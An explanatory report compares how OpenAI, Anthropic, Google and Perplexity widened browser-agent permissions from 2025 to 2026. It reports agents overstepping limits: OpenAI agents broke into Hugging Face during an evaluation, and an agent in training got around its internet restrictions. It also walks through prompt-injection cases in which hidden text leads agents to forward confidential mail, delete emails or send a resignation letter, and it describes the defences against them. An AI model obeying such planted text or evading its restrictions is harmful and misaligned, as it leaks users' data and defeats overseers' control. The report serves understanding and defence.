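# How Anthropic, Google and Perplexity staged permissions for their browser agents, compared with OpenAI

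## What permissions a browser agent has and how they are widened

A browser agent is an AI system that uses web pages on a user's behalf by reading, clicking, typing, moving between sites and sometimes signing in. A user might ask it to find a restaurant table, compare flights or file an expense report, and then leave it to work. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, four companies released browser agents: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which put its agent into the Chrome browser; and Perplexity, an AI search company with its own browser, Comet.

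Each company limited who could use its agent and what the agent could do without asking the user first. Each later changed those limits, mostly by loosening them. Comparing how fast the companies moved, and why, requires knowing what the limits were.

### How the agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (January 2025), which announced the model behind the company's first browser agent, Operator, describes the steps. The user types a goal. Software takes a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model, which uses this and earlier screenshots to choose a next step, then issues an action such as a click, a scroll or typing. A new screenshot shows the result, and the loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

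Browser agents commonly read a page either as a screenshot or as text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, describes the text method. The code around the model extracts text from the page's underlying structure, or from its accessibility tree (the outline of buttons, labels and headings that browsers produce for screen readers), and numbers each element. The model replies with the number of the element to click, and the code clicks it. With a screenshot, the model has to pick a point on the screen instead. Some agents use both methods. In the design that *Building Browser Agents* (2025) sets out, the agent gets a fresh outline of the page after every action and takes a screenshot when the outline leaves something out.

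The choice affects what the agent sees and when. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down the page, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. One that reads the page's structure may have the button from the start, and may also receive text that no human visitor would notice. An agent with a whole form in view can fill dozens of fields in a single action. *Building Browser Agents* counts that as a gain in speed, but it also makes the agent harder to supervise, because many fields can change between one glance and the next.

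Browser agents also make ordinary mistakes. In OpenAI's January 2025 trials, the model entered a shopping list into a to-do app in all 10 attempts, but completed a search for a townhouse that met a buyer's criteria in only 3 of 10. Those figures are old, but *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for the agent it launched in Chrome in January 2026, still warns that the agent may add the wrong quantity of an item to a cart or complete a purchase without permission. So some limits would make sense even if nobody attacked these systems.

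### Why a logged-in session matters

When a person signs in to a website, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that lets the site recognise them on later page loads. During this logged-in session, an agent working in the browser can open the person's mailbox, company dashboard or shop account without a password, and has the same permissions there as the person.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent has to cross that boundary to be useful. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, warns that an unrestricted agent would let an attacker who controlled it bypass the boundary between sites, and that the damage could be severe in a browser on the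 user's own machine, where the user is already signed in to many sites.

One option is to give the agent a separate browser, as OpenAI does with the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer tasks. As of late 2026, this browser runs on a remote computer, keeps its own cookies, and cannot use the tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, a guide from the second half of 2026, describes a Chrome plugin that instead lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular browser, "including sites where you're already signed in".

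Once a user signs in to a site through the cloud browser, the sign-in lasts for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the data, so over some months an agent in a separate browser can still gain access to a good share of the user's accounts. OpenAI's secure sign-in form hides the password from the model, as does Google's password manager when it signs the Chrome agent in to a site. Neither restricts what the agent can do in the account afterwards.

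"Cloud" here describes where the browser runs. Google's Chrome agent also uses a model in the cloud, but it acts on the user's own device, as 9to5Google (2026) reported when the agent launched.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection shapes most of these limits. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a page, email or document, and an agent that reads them may obey as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the AI as the target instead of a person.

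In a November 2025 post, Anthropic described a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but also contains white text on a white background, which the agent can read and the user cannot see. The text tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent complies, the user still gets the drafts and has no reason to suspect anything. The agent uses access the user gave it, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into a computer.

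An agent may follow instructions in a stranger's email because the model has to read the email to do its job, and the email then sits in the same context as the user's request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains but not what a visitor's agent does next, and the agent can fail to make that distinction. A person reading the same email would rarely be confused about whose instructions to follow. Models can be trained to tell the difference, and all the companies do this, but Parker considers any model that plans its actions from untrusted web content inherently vulnerable.

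Testers at Anthropic and OpenAI have made prompt injection attacks work against their own companies' agents. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (August 2025) reported that an email posing as an employer's security notice had led Claude to delete a user's mail without asking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a test in which a tester's software planted a message in an inbox. When the user then asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. Both companies reported these cases together with new defences, so the cases do not show how the products behaved afterwards. But OpenAI also wrote that it does not expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved. The attack success rates that companies publish (the share of attempted injections in a given test that made the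 agent do what the attacker wanted) have fallen but have not reached zero in every test.

If some injections will always get through, the next best thing is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Anthropic said browsing makes the problem worse because an agent on the web reads material from a vast number of sources and can take many kinds of action, both of which permissions can limit.

### Five dimensions of permission

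A browser agent's permissions cover who may use it, which sites it may access, which actions it may take, whose session it works in, and who approves each step.

The audience is the easiest to observe because companies announce it. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers of its expensive Pro plan as a research preview, an early release to a limited group that the company presents as unfinished and uses to collect evidence. The widest stage is general availability, when a company declares that a product has left testing and is open to its intended customers, who may still be only the paying ones. Companies can also vary access by plan. Google allows AI Pro subscribers 20 auto browse tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers 200, according to its help page. Widening the audience exposes more people to the risk without changing the risk to each person.

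Companies, users and employers can all set site permissions, the rules about which websites an agent may read or act on. Companies block whole categories of sites. OpenAI blocked gambling and adult sites for Operator in January 2025, and Anthropic blocked financial services and pirated content for Claude that August. Users allow or refuse individual sites, and employers can impose their own lists. Chrome's design, as planned in December 2025, also separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, with software deciding which ones the task requires. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type. None of these rules stops an attack carried out through a permitted site, as in the inbox example. The task requires the mail site, so the site is permitted, and the attack both enters and leaves through it.

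A browser agent's actions rise roughly in risk from reading to filling in a form, sending a message and buying something. Even reading has some risk, because a web address that the agent makes up can send private data to whoever runs the site, so Chrome restricts such addresses to known public ones. The companies set different limits on the riskier actions. According to Google's help page, the agent asks before it sends a message or submits a form, and hands control back to the user for the final step of a payment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in its 2026 version, prohibits purchases altogether. It also prohibits following instructions found in emails or web content, but it cannot guarantee this, because a prompt injection succeeds when the agent fails to recognise it, whereas a checkout is recognisable.

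Users can give a browser agent access to only some of their logged-in accounts. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, they could run the agent logged out, or sign it in only to particular sites for a given task. OpenAI advised them to stay logged out whenever the task allowed. Logged-out mode is enough for comparing hotel prices but not for summarising an inbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* records that the company has since withdrawn the browser, which it was still promoting in December 2025.

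Approval, the fifth matter, has changed the most. Anthropic's 2026 guide offers three modes. In the manual mode, Claude stops before each action for the user to allow or deny it, a pause called an action confirmation. In the automatic mode, software checks each action, allows those it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. If Claude keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking the user. In the third mode, actions are not checked, although a few steps, such as entering sensitive information into a website, still require the user's consent, and the prohibitions still hold. According to The Hans India's undated report *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, users of Perplexity's Comet can instead do a task themselves, allow the assistant to do it once, or give it standing permission. The assistant still pauses for logins and purchases.

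Software can supplement the user's checks on the agent as well as replace them. In Chrome's December 2025 design, a second model reviews every action the first one proposes and blocks any that do not serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page itself, so hidden text on the page cannot reach it directly. The user still has to confirm purchases and messages.

User approval can fail as a safeguard because the agent may act without it or the user may approve the wrong thing. Google writes only that its agent "aims to ask", and the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, an outside assessment, notes that OpenAI's agent could in some cases continue on its own when the user did not answer a question. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called Anthropic's approach to the pilot the most open-eyed he had seen, but still thought it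 doomed because he did not find it reasonable to expect end users to judge these risks well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports his doubt about users, reporting that automatic review caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. However, this was the company's own test, and it concerned a programming tool, where the dangers differ from those in a mailbox.

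### How the dimensions move separately

Anthropic gave more people access to Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, but restricted what it could do. In the August 2025 pilot, 1,000 Max plan subscribers could use the extension, and Claude could make purchases if they approved. By 18 December 2025, Anthropic had opened the extension to every paid plan. By the time of the 2026 guide, it had prohibited Claude from making purchases, whatever the user's settings. It had also prohibited permanently deleting emails, which a malicious message had got Claude to do in testing.

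OpenAI let its cloud browser do more without changing which plans could use it. According to the July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the tool was available on paid plans other than Go, the cheapest, and worked only on public pages. If a site required a sign-in or a payment, the task stopped. A few months later, ChatGPT could work in signed-in accounts and, after asking, make some payments. Users can let ChatGPT review new sites itself or allow it on every site, which OpenAI advises against. Under either setting, it still asks for confirmation before paying for something.

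A company can also require fewer approvals without giving more users access. When Anthropic announced the general availability of its extension on 26 August 2026, every paid plan had already had access for eight months. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic said that Claude would now automatically approve actions it judged safe, unless the user switched this off. On 22 October it added that automatic approval would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

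## How OpenAI widened its agents' permissions

In 2025 OpenAI released four products that let ChatGPT act on the web or make purchases, and by the autumn of 2026 it had closed or absorbed all of them. It merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, then replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work. By early September 2026 it was telling users that the older agent was "no longer available". Instant Checkout, which let users buy things inside a chat, ended in March 2026, and the Atlas browser was due to stop working on 9 August. The successors kept most of the permissions, though one at first did less than the product it replaced.

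### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) described an agent with its own browser, separate from the user's, so it started without access to any of the user's accounts. The user granted that access by taking over the browser. According to Capacity's *OpenAI unveils Operator*, users could take control at any point, particularly to enter sensitive information, and OpenAI said Operator would not collect or screenshot what they typed. Operator also asked the user before finalising any significant action.

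On 17 July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's release notes, Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got it that day, and Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August. In under seven months, access had expanded from one expensive plan in one country to most of the paid plans. OpenAI limited the number of messages instead, to 400 a month for Pro and 40 for Plus and Team.

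The new agent could also do more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, lists Operator's remote browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. With all of these in one agent, an attack could start in one tool or service and take data from another. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a user asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group. While researching, the agent reads a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an outside site.

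OpenAI acknowledged that the risk was higher and added supervision. VentureBeat reported at launch that the agent asked before submitting a form or sending an email, and that it had a Watch Mode for sensitive tasks, which paused the work if the user became inactive. The Decoder reported that sending email required Watch Mode and that OpenAI blocked some tasks, such as bank transfers. Users still logged in by taking over the remote browser, and the agent then carried on in the signed-in account. The cookies persisted, so the next task could also start signed in.

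Users could also set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. Watch Mode presumably limited these tasks, since the agent could not send email overnight if it stopped when nobody was watching. For enterprise customers, the agent was off until an administrator turned it on, and these customers could ask OpenAI to block particular sites.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. It let users buy directly from a product listing in a ChatGPT answer, without an agent clicking through a shop. Orders went through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had built with the payments company Stripe. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced the feature for Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States, who could buy from US sellers on Etsy, and promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon. Even users on the free plan could make purchases,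 but only from approved sellers. Because the transaction involved no unfamiliar web pages, it carried much less risk of prompt injection than a browser agent with a credit card.

OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT lasted five months. Tessa Vaughn reported in Forkast that it ended on 4 March 2026 and that OpenAI admitted to CNBC on 24 March that the initial version had shortcomings. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes an earlier OpenAI statement that used the words "temporary" and "scale back", so the company may at first have meant a pause. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that checkout would move to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT and that the protocol would continue in other forms. Vaughn's article is about payment systems built for a volume of sales that had not arrived, which suggests that OpenAI retreated for commercial reasons,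 not security ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record no return of Instant Checkout between late June and the end of October 2026, but they do list narrower shopping features, including restaurant booking through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp from 10 August.

### Atlas and the user's own sessions

Atlas, which OpenAI released for Mac on 21 October 2025, let the agent work in the user's own browser session. Operator and ChatGPT agent had used a remote browser containing only the logins the user had made there. Atlas was a browser for everyday use, and OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Anyone on the Free, Plus, Pro or Go plan could install it, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got agent mode, which OpenAI called a preview.

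OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives the agent's limits at launch. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps or files on the computer. On some sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could run it logged out and could use a switch in the address bar to stop ChatGPT from seeing a given site.

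Outside those sensitive sites, supervision was optional. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to" (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). The launch post still advised users to monitor the agent, though users who do so save little time.

In the same post, OpenAI said it had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the agent (attacking its own system to find weaknesses) but admitted that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Two months later, on 22 December 2025, it described how it had automated part of that work for Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewards for success, to train software to attack the agent, then patched the weaknesses this exposed before criminals could exploit them. The attack that made the agent send a resignation letter instead of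 an out-of-office reply came from this programme.

In its December post, OpenAI doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved and conceded that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said OpenAI could build an agent people trust by investing heavily in automated attacks, training against them and responding quickly to new ones. This is a plan for staying ahead of attackers indefinitely, with no point at which the problem is over and a limit can safely be removed.

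### From Atlas to Chrome and ChatGPT Work

In May 2026 OpenAI put an agent into Chrome, a browser many people already used. Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows* lists a Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, among the company's updates at the time. According to OpenAI's guide *Codex Chrome extension*, as it stood in June 2026, the extension is for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser, on sites such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. For public pages, OpenAI directed users to a separate browser inside Codex. Atlas had offered logged-in and logged-out use as modes of one browser, whereas with Codex the user or the agent chose between them by picking a browser.

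In the extension, the main check was that Codex asked before using each new site. The user could allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Another setting, which OpenAI labelled "Elevated Risk", turned off this question for every site. Codex had to ask every time before using browsing history, because history can contain search terms and internal addresses that a malicious page might trick it into copying elsewhere. On 31 August 2026 OpenAI extended the browser extension, by then under the ChatGPT name, to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

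OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on 9 July 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT Work and a new desktop app. It gave users about 30 days to save their data and directed them to the desktop app or the Chrome extension, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app lifted three of the limits Atlas had in October 2025. Its built-in browser let the agent download files, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and ChatGPT Work could use local files and other desktop apps with the user's permission.

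The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work began with tighter limits than the agent it replaced. Users could sign Operator in to websites in January 2025, and could later do the same with ChatGPT agent. In July 2026 OpenAI restricted the cloud browser to public pages, a limit that lasted nearly seven weeks. On 25 August it allowed Plus and Pro users to sign the cloud browser in to some websites, and suggested using it to book an appointment at the driver-licensing office, fill in passport renewal forms and check prices in an insurer's portal.

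Users signing in no longer had to take over the remote browser to type a password, as they had with Operator. Instead, a second model checked the request for signs of phishing, and ChatGPT then showed them a form. As of late 2026, OpenAI keeps takeover for when the agent gets stuck on a task, and some websites still leave the final step to the user.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, written the day after the change, shows why users wanted it. The reviewer spends much of the week on sites that need a login, checking analytics and sponsor bookings, which an agent confined to public pages could not do. Notebookcheck objected that the agent keeps the signed-in session afterwards, which it considered a bigger problem than the password.

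Two other changes meant users did less to start and watch tasks. First, from 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro users could have ChatGPT Work begin a task whenever a new Gmail message arrived. An outsider can therefore start a task by emailing a user who has set this up, although any action that needs approval still waits for the user. Second, the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer and pauses only for information, a sign-in or a confirmation, whereas ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode stopped when the user went away. As of late 2026, OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes no equivalent of Watch Mode.

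OpenAI also changed the default for employers. Enterprise administrators had to switch ChatGPT agent on, whereas ChatGPT Work on web and mobile was off for a two-week preview and then came on automatically unless they had opted out.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that work continuously on their own cloud computers, even between conversations. The user decides what a dot may do alone. At launch, dots were available to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. On 13 November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for something on behalf of a Pro subscriber in the United States (*Note de lansare*, 2026, the Romanian edition of OpenAI's release notes). The user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Neither the agent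 nor the shop sees the real card number.

Wallet makes payment easier, but the user still has to approve each purchase. OpenAI had required approval for significant actions since Operator, and it kept that requirement while loosening the limits on audience, sites, session and supervision. The remaining weakness is in deciding which actions count as significant. Reading an inbox or opening a page does not normally require confirmation, but those actions may be all an attacker needs to obtain private information.

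### OpenAI's case for widening

OpenAI argues that it releases an agent early with limits, learns from how people use it and then relaxes the limits. It called Operator a research preview and said feedback from the first users would improve it. It built ChatGPT agent's controls on Operator's. When it announced that it was shutting down Atlas, it credited the people who had taken "a leap of faith on a new browser" with teaching it how agents could help, according to MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

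There are good reasons to widen permissions as people use an agent. Testers inside a company cannot reproduce the variety of sites, requests and mistakes that the public will produce, and an agent that asks too often teaches people to click "allow" without reading. But usage shows what people want, not necessarily what is safe. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI changed the default for new health-data connections so that ChatGPT would no longer ask before each use of the data, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI said it did this because more than 70% of users of the health feature had already chosen that setting. That is a sensible reason to change a default, but the figure does not measure how often the setting leads to a leak. The August announcement about signed-in websites likewise described safeguards but gave no attack success rate.

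Learning from use also depends on someone noticing failures, and a user may not notice a successful injection, as in Anthropic's example of the hidden email. Someone who discovers a leak months later may never connect it with the agent. So a lack of reported harm is weak evidence for giving an agent more freedom, and evidence from supervised use is even weaker when the agent will be unsupervised. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. If so, few reported attacks in a first year with a few paying subscribers would not predict few attacks in a second year with many more.

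OpenAI's best reply is its automated attack programme, which looks for weaknesses without waiting for victims to report them. This answers only part of the objection, because a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. OpenAI has also added defences that don't depend on the agent recognising an attack, such as the confirmation before payment. Some websites offer tools directly to ChatGPT, and OpenAI runs a separate check on what information each tool would receive before ChatGPT uses it. Measures like these support the wider permissions better than the absence of complaints does.

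### The pauses of August and September 2026

If OpenAI adjusts permissions to what it learns, it should sometimes tighten them after bad news. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for OpenAI's most capable models. Inference means running a model rather than training it.

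The pauses seem to have applied to training and internal use, not to consumer agents. OpenAI's release notes for August and September 2026 don't mention withdrawing or newly restricting a browser agent because of them. The cloud browser gained access to signed-in sites on 25 August, a week after OpenAI announced the first pause. Dots, which run on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared on 29 September, within days of the second. Some doubt remains because the September wording, read literally, could cover consumer agents, which use tools all the time.

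When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it added monitoring for consumers to catch cases in which an agent might have misread the user's instructions. If OpenAI detects such a case, it may pause or stop the conversation until the user has reviewed it.

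## Anthropic: a small preview, then wider access and automatic approval

Anthropic's browser agent worked in the user's own tabs and signed-in accounts from the start. Claude in Chrome, first called Claude for Chrome, is an extension that runs in the user's existing Chrome browser. OpenAI's agent did not work in the user's own session until Atlas, which came out two months after Anthropic's pilot began. Working in the user's own session is riskier, and Anthropic limited the danger by keeping the audience small.

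### From 1,000 testers to every paid plan

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic gave the extension to 1,000 subscribers on Max, a plan that cost up to $200 a month, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). Other Max users could join a waitlist. In its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

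Anthropic argued that AI would inevitably work in browsers because so much work happens there, and, like OpenAI, it said it needed to learn from real use. Its new safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but it wanted such figures "much closer to zero" before it made the extension more widely available. It did not specify a target rate.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the later expansions. On 16 September, three weeks after the pilot began, the company expanded it tenfold to 10,000 Max users, and on 29 September it admitted the remaining Max users on the waitlist. On 24 November it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and relabelled it a beta, a stage between research preview and general availability. On 18 December, less than four months after the pilot began, it added all the other paid plans.

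Of these steps, only the November one came with a published measurement. Anthropic reported that its newest model and improved safeguards had cut the attack rate to about 1% on an internal test, and that these improvements had "informed our decision" to move to a beta. It added that 1% was still a meaningful risk. The release notes give no attack rate for the September or December steps. Anthropic may have relied on the November figures in December, since they were only 24 days old, but the December notes describe new features instead.

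Several of the features that came with wider access also let Claude work with less supervision. From 16 September it could continue a long task while the user looked at another tab. From 24 November users could schedule tasks to repeat, and could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. Anthropic was therefore cutting approvals nine months before it announced automatic approval. In December it also let employers switch the extension off across the company or restrict the sites it could use.

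Even in the pilot, users could turn off most confirmations through an experimental "autonomous mode". Anthropic ran all its published pilot tests in that mode, so the figures measure how Claude behaved with nobody checking its steps. They are therefore better evidence for a later, less supervised product than a lack of complaints from users who were supervising Claude.

### General availability and the leftover beta label

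Anthropic made the extension generally available on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) and @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026) both give that date. Since every paying customer already had access, the main practical change was automatic approval.

Earlier that month Anthropic had rebuilt the extension's side panel, the strip beside the web page where the user types requests, to run as a session of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for longer office tasks. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Max and Team subscribers got the new panel at once, and Pro subscribers would get it over the following weeks. Automatic approval is the default in this panel, so many users got the new default when they got the panel.

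The day after the declaration, Diario TI noticed that Anthropic's Help Center and the extension's Chrome Web Store page still called the product a beta, and that Anthropic's documentation did not explain why. In an older version of its permissions guide, from 2 August 2026, Anthropic described the extension as generally available in Cowork and in Claude Code, its programming tool, and "in beta in the Chrome browser". So the label applied only to the side panel, even though users could give Claude the same browsing tasks through the other two products.

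Anthropic declared general availability on 26 August but removed the label page by page. It was still in the permissions guide on 30 August and was gone by 12 November. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* did not have it on 24 November, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still had it on 21 November, in almost the same words as before the launch. Most likely nobody had updated that sentence, though Anthropic may still have regarded the new panel as unfinished, since it was still reaching some Pro subscribers in late November. The leftover label did not restrict what anyone could do.

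### The limits at the pilot and in November 2026

The table compares the rules in the pilot announcement with those in Anthropic's help pages as they stood in November 2026.

| | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1,000 Max subscribers | All paid plans, but off by default for Enterprise |
| Financial sites | Blocked | Open if the user agrees |
| Adult and piracy sites | Blocked | Blocked |
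| Purchases | Claude asked first | On the list of prohibited actions |
| Permanent deletion | Not among the named actions needing confirmation | Allowed with consent, after a prohibition that still stood in August 2026 |
| Usual approval | The user confirmed high-risk actions | Software checks actions, and the user decides on a few |
| Browser | The user's own Chrome | The user's own Chrome, or a separate browser in the desktop app |

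Anthropic only partly loosened its limit on financial sites. Claude may open a bank's website if the user agrees, but it may not make a payment or a trade there. This protects the user's money better than their information. Anthropic's safety page gives the example of a hidden instruction that tells Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in a document. The limit on payments would not prevent this, because Claude could do it by reading one site and typing into another. Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, so it now permits some uses that it recommends avoiding.

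Anthropic had prohibited purchases by 2 August 2026, even as it widened other permissions. This is unexpected if it was widening permissions because attacks were failing more often, and the guide gives no reason for it. Perhaps Anthropic stopped allowing the highest-stakes actions because software was taking over the approval of ordinary ones.

Anthropic's treatment of deletion does not fit that explanation well. Its guide still prohibited permanent deletion on 30 August 2026, days after general availability, but by 12 November Anthropic had moved it to the list of actions that need the user's explicit permission. Asking for confirmation would have interrupted the attack in the pilot tests, in which Claude deleted a user's emails, but confirmation helps only if the user notices that the request is strange.

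Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about purchases. In the August announcement of the new side panel, the company wrote that Claude "still asks before" steps such as making a purchase, which implies that a user could approve one. The permissions guide is probably the better authority because it lists the rules in detail, and Anthropic kept the ban on purchases when it revised the guide after that announcement.

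On the day of general availability, Anthropic also released a browser inside the Cowork desktop app. The company's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes it as separate from the user's own browser, with no access to their tabs or logins unless they choose to share them. As of late November, Cowork uses this browser by default for people who do not already have the extension. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction, from a separate browser towards the user's own, and both companies now offer both kinds.

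Users of the extension can also log in without exposing their passwords to Claude. The password manager 1Password fills in each login after the user approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. This feature is still in beta on Macs.

### The three approval modes

Users choose "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" or "Skip all approvals" in a menu beside the chat box. The manual and skip modes are older, and were previously named "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". When the security company LayerX examined the extension in spring 2026, it had only those two modes, so users had to either answer Claude's questions or have no check at all. The automatic mode added a needed option between the two.

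Manual approval works differently in the two versions of the side panel. In the classic panel, which users can still switch back to, Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude acts independently within it and asks again only for sensitive steps or other sites. In the Cowork panel, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan, and the user can allow just that action or everything on that website. Even on a site the user always allows, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, such as giving another app access to an account.

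When the software blocks an action in automatic mode, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. In late August, Anthropic warned that the extra checking made this mode use more of a subscriber's allowance than the others. That warning was gone from the guide by November. Anthropic still recommends watching Claude closely, or going back to manual approval, for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

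When Claude is in skip mode, "nothing checks its actions automatically", according to the guide. But the guide also lists four kinds of action that need explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering potentially sensitive information into websites, and permanent deletion. Both statements can be true if Claude itself stops to ask and no separate software enforces the rule. In that case, the last limits in skip mode depend on the model following its own instructions, which it stops doing when a prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic does not explain whether the rule is enforced by Claude alone or by separate software.

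The guide is also unclear about whether Claude asks before downloading an ordinary file in skip mode. Claude asks before downloading a file on a site the user has chosen to always allow, but downloads are missing from the list of actions that need permission in every mode. A separate rule prohibits downloads from untrusted sources.

The safety page also contradicts itself. It lists "inputting sensitive data" as something Claude may not do, but elsewhere includes it among the steps Claude asks the user to confirm, and the permissions guide allows it with consent. The page also describes a classifier (software trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe) that checks every action before it runs, but further down it describes this screening as part of the automatic mode. The prohibitions on purchases and trades are clearer, and a careful user would do better to rely on those than on the exact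 wording about consent.

When a user lets Claude see a page, a record of it also remains after the task ends. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and whatever is visible becomes part of the conversation. Since the side panel became a Cowork session, Anthropic saves that conversation to the user's history, where the user can reopen it on other devices. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts. That would prevent much of the harm described here, but the user would lose some of the convenience of an agent that is already signed in.

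### How the safeguards work

Anthropic's safeguards apply before release, when Claude reads a page, and when it is about to act. Anthropic illustrates how they work together with a vendor's email whose hidden white text tells Claude, while it is drafting replies, to forward confidential messages.

Anthropic first trains Claude to recognise such an email. In November 2025 the company said it placed injections in simulated web content during training and rewarded the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sounded official or urgent. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, it was drawing on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

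Claude then opens the email with a tool call, a request to the software around the model, and the text comes back as a tool result. A detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans the result for signs of an injection. If it finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and to check with the user if necessary. As Anthropic describes it, Claude still makes the decision and can get it wrong. The company first used these probes with Claude Opus 4.5, which it released on the day the extension became a beta.

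Suppose Claude misses the attack and starts to forward the messages. In automatic mode, a classifier compares the proposed action with the user's original request. The user asked for draft replies, so the classifier blocks forwarding mail to a stranger. This check is new since the pilot, and Claude Code uses the same mechanism. Anthropic's descriptions differ on how often the check runs. The permissions guide refers to every action, while the side-panel announcement mentions a check before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file.

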